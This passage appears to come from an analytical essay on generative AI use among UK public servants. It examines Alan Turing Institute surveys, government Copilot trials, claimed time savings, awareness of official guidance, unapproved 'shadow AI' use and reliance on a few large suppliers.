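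In June 2025, the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* presented the 41% alongside results from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The 20,000 civil servants in the trial reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or a little more than two hours over five days. That is about a seventh of the 15 hours in the example. The comparison is rough because the trial covered one product and participants estimated their own savings, but it shows that exposure can be much greater than the time saved. Esnaashari and colleagues later added that rising expectations at work might take up any time staff saved.

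The government wrote that AI could support "up to 41% of tasks", although the study's figure was a share of time. It also wrote that AI could cut the effort civil servants spend on email by over 70%. The researchers had scored activities for their potential to be supported by AI, but they had not timed anyone writing emails with and without it, so their scores can't show that AI would save this much effort.

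### Work that needs more care

A high score also doesn't make a task worth handing over to AI. In interviews and focus groups linked to the diaries, staff said most of their administration was essential. One teacher found that writing reports on individual students informed her teaching. A maternity worker said of her records, "If it's not documented, it didn't happen". A detail missing from an AI-drafted record could matter years later in a legal case. Staff generally welcomed AI if employers introduced it carefully and with oversight, but wanted people to keep doing work that needs empathy, professional judgement or risk assessment.

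Hashem and colleagues urged particular care where decisions could directly affect someone's liberty or wellbeing, and where work involves high-stakes communication or sensitive information. These cautions matter because the same activity can carry very different risks. "Writing reports" might mean summarising a meeting about car parking or advising a court on whether a child should stay with her parents. Both could receive the same exposure score, so an employer should base oversight of each task on what could go wrong.

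For the report to the court, a social worker who knows the family should check every statement against the case notes and be free to discard the draft. The notes should go only into a tool the employer has approved for such data. Telling a parent about the recommendation is better left to a person, who can answer questions and notice if the parent has misunderstood. This is stricter than the Playbook's general requirement that people validate high-risk decisions, and it takes time. If checking the draft means rereading the whole file, AI may not save the social worker any time.

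The Turing's first projects with the Department for Transport were less sensitive. In one, the department would build a chatbot to answer internal questions about recruitment, and the Turing would evaluate it. The other was a tool to find policy documents for staff preparing briefings. Mistakes in either could still mislead a job applicant or a minister, so the people checking the answers need a way to report faults. Among the doctors who mainly used generative AI, only one in five knew how to raise a concern.

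## The 2025 survey and the recommendations of November 2026

In March 2025, Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers: 999 in the UK, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 in seven EU countries. They again recruited through Prolific and did not weight the answers. They published the results in November 2026 with three recommendations for governments and employers.

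In the UK, 55% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 36% said their organisation had formally adopted AI, and 65% were concerned about a lack of guidance. Use also exceeded organisational adoption in the other three regions. The gap was widest in the EU, where 65% had used generative AI and 19% reported organisational adoption.

The researchers took this gap as a sign of bottom-up adoption. As in 2023, they did not ask who had supplied each tool, so the gap shows only that at least 19% of UK respondents, or about a third of users, used generative AI without reporting that their organisation had adopted it. The true share is probably higher, because some people whose employers have adopted AI don't use it, though some respondents may not have known what their employer had bought.

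### How much use grew

In 2023, 22% of the people Bright and colleagues surveyed were using generative AI, so use in the UK seems to have more than doubled in sixteen months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 22% covers active users, while the 55% appears to include people who had tried generative AI and stopped. Across all four regions, 74% had used some kind of AI but only 63% still did. If UK users of generative AI had stopped at the same rate, the share still using it would be about 47%.

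The surveys also covered different occupations. The 2023 survey was limited to health, education, social care and the emergency services, while the 2025 survey was open to the whole public sector, including finance, transport and policy staff. The wider coverage probably did little to inflate the rise in use, because about three-quarters of the 2025 UK respondents worked in professions that roughly match those of 2023, and about 62% of them had used some kind of AI, compared with a little under 60% of the rest. Use clearly grew a great deal, but neither survey gives a reliable national rate.

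The 2025 figures for other kinds of AI are harder to interpret. Esnaashari and colleagues defined decision-support and perceptive AI with examples from healthcare, such as predicting missed appointments, so a town planner might not have known whether her software counted. Their definition of generative AI named ChatGPT, which most people would recognise.

### Who had heard of the Framework

Only 8% of UK respondents, about 80 people, said they knew of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government. The researchers concluded that the main problem was policy failing to reach workers, rather than a lack of policy.

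The government had replaced the Framework with the Playbook a month before the survey, and the questionnaire did not mention the Playbook. However, the Framework had been available for over a year, and anyone who had read it would probably have remembered it. It matters more that the Framework was intended for civil servants, since only 21% of the UK respondents worked in central government. Awareness among central government staff would have been about 38% if all 80 people who knew of the Framework worked there, and 8% if they were spread evenly across the sample. The researchers do not give a breakdown.

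The answers themselves are also unreliable. Nearly 30% of South African respondents and 9% of Americans said they knew of the Framework. Few American public workers have any reason to read British civil service guidance, so some people were evidently ticking titles that sounded familiar. Esnaashari and colleagues accept that such answers are likely to be inflated. If British respondents overclaimed as often as Americans, hardly any of them knew the document. The same doubt applies to the nearly 50% of South Africans who said they knew their own national AI policy framework. Including an invented title in the list would have shown how common overclaiming was.

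Overclaiming strengthens the case that very few UK staff knew of the Framework. But a nurse who has never heard of it can still be well informed if she knows her hospital's rules on ChatGPT, and the questionnaire did not ask about employers' own policies. As in 2023, the answers do not show whether guidance was missing or staff had not read it. The researchers also suggest that government frameworks had changed workers' experience little since 2023, but the earlier survey asked only people who used generative AI, and asked them about their own workplace.

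A survey of people closer to the Playbook's intended readers gives the conclusion more support. In July and August 2025, Global Government Forum received 287 responses from UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs. About 32% said their organisation was providing enough guidance or policy on the safe use of generative AI, and 31% disagreed. Only a fifth said their organisation had a clear process for evaluating and buying AI. The survey was small and did not ask whether respondents had read the Playbook.

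The best evidence comes from the Department for Business and Trade, which had its own rules. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), researchers interviewed 13 people there with licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot and six colleagues without them. Some licence holders had not read the security guidance or thought it irrelevant to their job. Others confused Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate tool they could also use. Many of those without licences could not recall any departmental guidance. The researchers interviewed only 19 people, but guidance that applied to them had still not reached some of them. Nobody has shown that suitable guidance even existed for the care workers in the Turing sample.

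### Managers, induction and the tools themselves

Esnaashari and colleagues first recommend that governments and employers spread guidance through supervisors, build it into induction and training, and attach it to the tools staff use. Across the four regions, 77% of supervisors had used generative AI, compared with 62% of other staff, and supervisors tended to know more of the guidelines.

Government trials confirm that managers influence whether people use AI. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) describes managers encouraging staff to apply for licences and colleagues demonstrating the product to each other. At the Department for Business and Trade, some people used Copilot less if their manager was hesitant about it. It is less certain that managers would also pass on the rules, since an enthusiastic manager might show her team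 how to summarise an inbox without mentioning personal data.

Induction training would help, but many staff will miss or forget it. The Department for Work and Pensions offered training during its trial, yet most of the 19 users interviewed did not remember attending a formal session. In the survey of users, 89% had learned by exploring the tool themselves. Several interviewees wished they'd had a session at the start, and some asked for a short sheet of tips and example prompts for their department.

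This makes the third channel seem most promising. People who learn by trying things out would see a rule just before pasting in a document. A notice on the screen could also tell them which version of Copilot they were using. But an employer can do this only with tools it controls. A hospital, for example, can't put its policy inside a nurse's personal ChatGPT account. None of these studies compares the three channels, so this ranking is a judgement.

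The government had started doing part of what the paper advises before it appeared. In October 2025 it launched a training drive for all civil servants because, according to the UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025), only 28% of them felt confident using AI at work.

### Who needs training most

The second recommendation is to target training and support at frontline workers and at professions such as social welfare and housing. Frontline workers in the survey used generative AI at least as much as others but knew less about the guidelines. Social welfare and housing had the lowest use of generative AI of any named profession, at 49%, and nearly 70% of respondents in that field were concerned about bias.

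The case for frontline staff is reasonable. The case for social welfare and housing is weaker than it looks, because the researchers combined all four regions. More than half of the 188 people in that profession worked in the UK, where use of AI was lower than elsewhere anyway. The UK figures alone look different:

| UK profession | Share of UK sample | Had used any AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
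|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 29% | 70% | 27% |
| Healthcare and public health | 25% | 58% | 33% |
| Social welfare and housing | 11% | 54% | 43% |
| Public safety and security | 10% | 59% | 37% |
| Legislation and governance | 8% | 51% | 42% |
| All UK respondents | 100% | 61% | 36% |

British social welfare and housing workers were only slightly below the UK average for AI use, and an above-average share said their organisation had adopted AI. With about 110 people in the group, neither difference means much. Most teachers and lecturers in the sample had used AI, but only about a quarter said their organisation had adopted it, a gap far too large to be chance. Education should come first if sectors are judged by unsupervised use.

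Social care still has a good claim because workers in social welfare and housing often used generative AI for meeting minutes, and a mistake in the minutes of a child protection meeting could affect whether a child stays at home. These workers' concern about bias may be well founded, so training should help them look for it rather than try to reassure them.

### What happens to the time saved

Esnaashari and colleagues want employers to track workload and wellbeing as well as efficiency. Across all regions, 79% of users said AI had improved their productivity, and 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. If employers respond to faster work by demanding more, measuring output alone will overstate the benefit.

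The 29% depends heavily on South Africa, where more than half of users reported raised expectations. The share was below 20% in each of the UK, the EU and the United States. South Africans made up about 31% of the generative AI users in the sample, so they probably account for more than half of those who reported raised expectations. The South African respondents were also younger and more likely to be supervisors or technology staff. It isn't clear that the UK is heading the same way, or even that South Africa is far ahead. According to ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026), an index by the research company Public First put both countries among the "uneven adopters".

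The survey contains little evidence that rising expectations are absorbing the time AI saves in the UK. This could change as employers provide AI themselves. A teacher who uses ChatGPT privately can keep the half hour she saves because her head teacher doesn't know about it, but a department that pays for licences will want to know what it gained from them.

In the trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who reported how they spent the time they saved said they put it into other work tasks. The evaluators wrote that users typically redirected their effort instead of reducing their workload. Most users seemed to like this, since 65% felt more fulfilled at work. One user had time for important projects that would otherwise have waited, and others took breaks they had previously had to skip. Extra work does not always make people worse off, which is a good reason to measure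 wellbeing directly.

The civil service could cheaply check whether people who save an hour a week with AI are under more or less stress than colleagues in similar jobs who save no time. For the UK Civil Service's *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, 343,961 civil servants answered a questionnaire that covered both the time they saved with AI and the conditions that cause stress at work. The published highlights give the two results separately. Schools and care providers have no equivalent survey of this size.

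### Do approved tools save time?

Esnaashari and colleagues also argue that staff whose employers have not supplied an approved tool are likely to be using consumer products on consumer terms, where the risks to privacy and security are greatest. More than 70% of respondents were worried about those risks. This is a reason for employers to buy or build approved tools, although the researchers did not make it a fourth recommendation. Government trials of Copilot offer a partial test of whether buying or building them would be worthwhile.

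Civil servants in the cross-government trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The figure is based on 7,115 survey responses, in which participants chose from ranges of time, and there was no comparison group. Seventeen percent of participants noticed no clear saving.

The Department for Work and Pensions went further by comparing 1,716 licence holders with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, up from 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI. The analysts had averaged across eight routine tasks, and their separate estimates for those tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for finding information, also average 19. The 19 minutes therefore appears to be the saving on a typical task, not over a whole day. Adding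 up all eight tasks would give more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour.

The Department for Business and Trade measured time savings most strictly. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable diaries. If someone discarded Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. On this basis, Copilot saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document and about 12 minutes on writing an email, but scheduling took longer with it. The method is perhaps too harsh, because a summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful.

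The department also watched 11 people do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately, and took under 13 minutes on average, against nearly 42 for those without it. But they analysed a spreadsheet more slowly and made more mistakes. Each group had only two or three people, so these results are at most suggestive. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, but they had collected little data on this.

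Together, the trials are decent evidence that an approved assistant saves office staff some time on drafting and summarising. They are much weaker evidence that it saves time for the people who most need one. The Department for Work and Pensions left Jobcentre staff out of its trial. The cross-government trial included frontline civil servants, but no teachers or nurses.

Everyday use was just as narrow in the Turing survey. More than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it, and direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. The survey also predates the wide use of AI agents. Some participants in the Government Digital Service trial experimented with Copilot agents and found that they struggled to identify which documents an answer had come from. An employer can't use the minutes saved on emails to work out how much time an agent would save on housing applications,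 or how long staff would need to check its work.

### Do staff stop using ChatGPT?

An approved tool protects data only if people use it instead of a consumer chatbot. The Copilot trials were designed to measure time, satisfaction and quality. The Department for Business and Trade's diary, for example, had no question about whether licence holders had stopped using ChatGPT.

Since the Turing survey, departments have provided more tools and set clear limits. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that officials could use only generative AI that their department had approved. At the Department for Education (2026), the approved chatbot was Copilot Chat, set up so that the department's data would not be used to train publicly available models. The rule applies to the department's own officials, not to teachers.

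Rules like this do not always change behaviour. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports an interviewee's remark that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones. That is one person's impression, but the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency, thinks unapproved use is likely to persist because staff take up new services faster than organisations can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* adds that, in the agency's view, people often turn to unapproved services because the approved ones don't meet their needs or because policies are unclear.

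Microsoft asked UK employees why they used unapproved AI, and 41% said it was what they were used to in their personal life, while 28% said their company offered no approved option. The figures are only a rough guide, because Microsoft sells approved tools and surveyed employees generally, not just public servants. If they are roughly right, supplying an approved tool would remove one common reason for using ChatGPT, but many staff would still use it because they are used to it, which was the more common reason.

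Employers should still supply an approved AI tool, because telling a social worker not to use ChatGPT for her case notes leaves her with the same paperwork. But the tool has to be good enough that she prefers it to ChatGPT, and buyers should ask staff whether they prefer it before renewing a contract.

### A few large suppliers

Esnaashari and colleagues think the 2023 paper's question about relying on a few technology companies has become more pressing. At least half of generative AI users named ChatGPT, followed by Copilot and Google's Gemini. That is more variety than in 2023, but the leading products still come from three large companies.

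The researchers do not discuss how this concern conflicts with the case for sanctioned tools. Buying an approved tool can reduce the risk to data while making the employer more dependent on its supplier. Someone with a free account can change chatbots in an afternoon, but a department that uses Copilot in its email, documents and meetings would find it much harder to switch. In the Government Digital Service trial, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. When the pilot at the Department for Business and Trade ended, some users struggled to readjust, especially those with disabilities.

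A second tool would give a department some bargaining power. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) now offers its staff both Copilot and a tool called DBT Assist. How much independence this gives the department depends on whose model DBT Assist uses, and on whether staff could do their work with DBT Assist if the price of Copilot went up.
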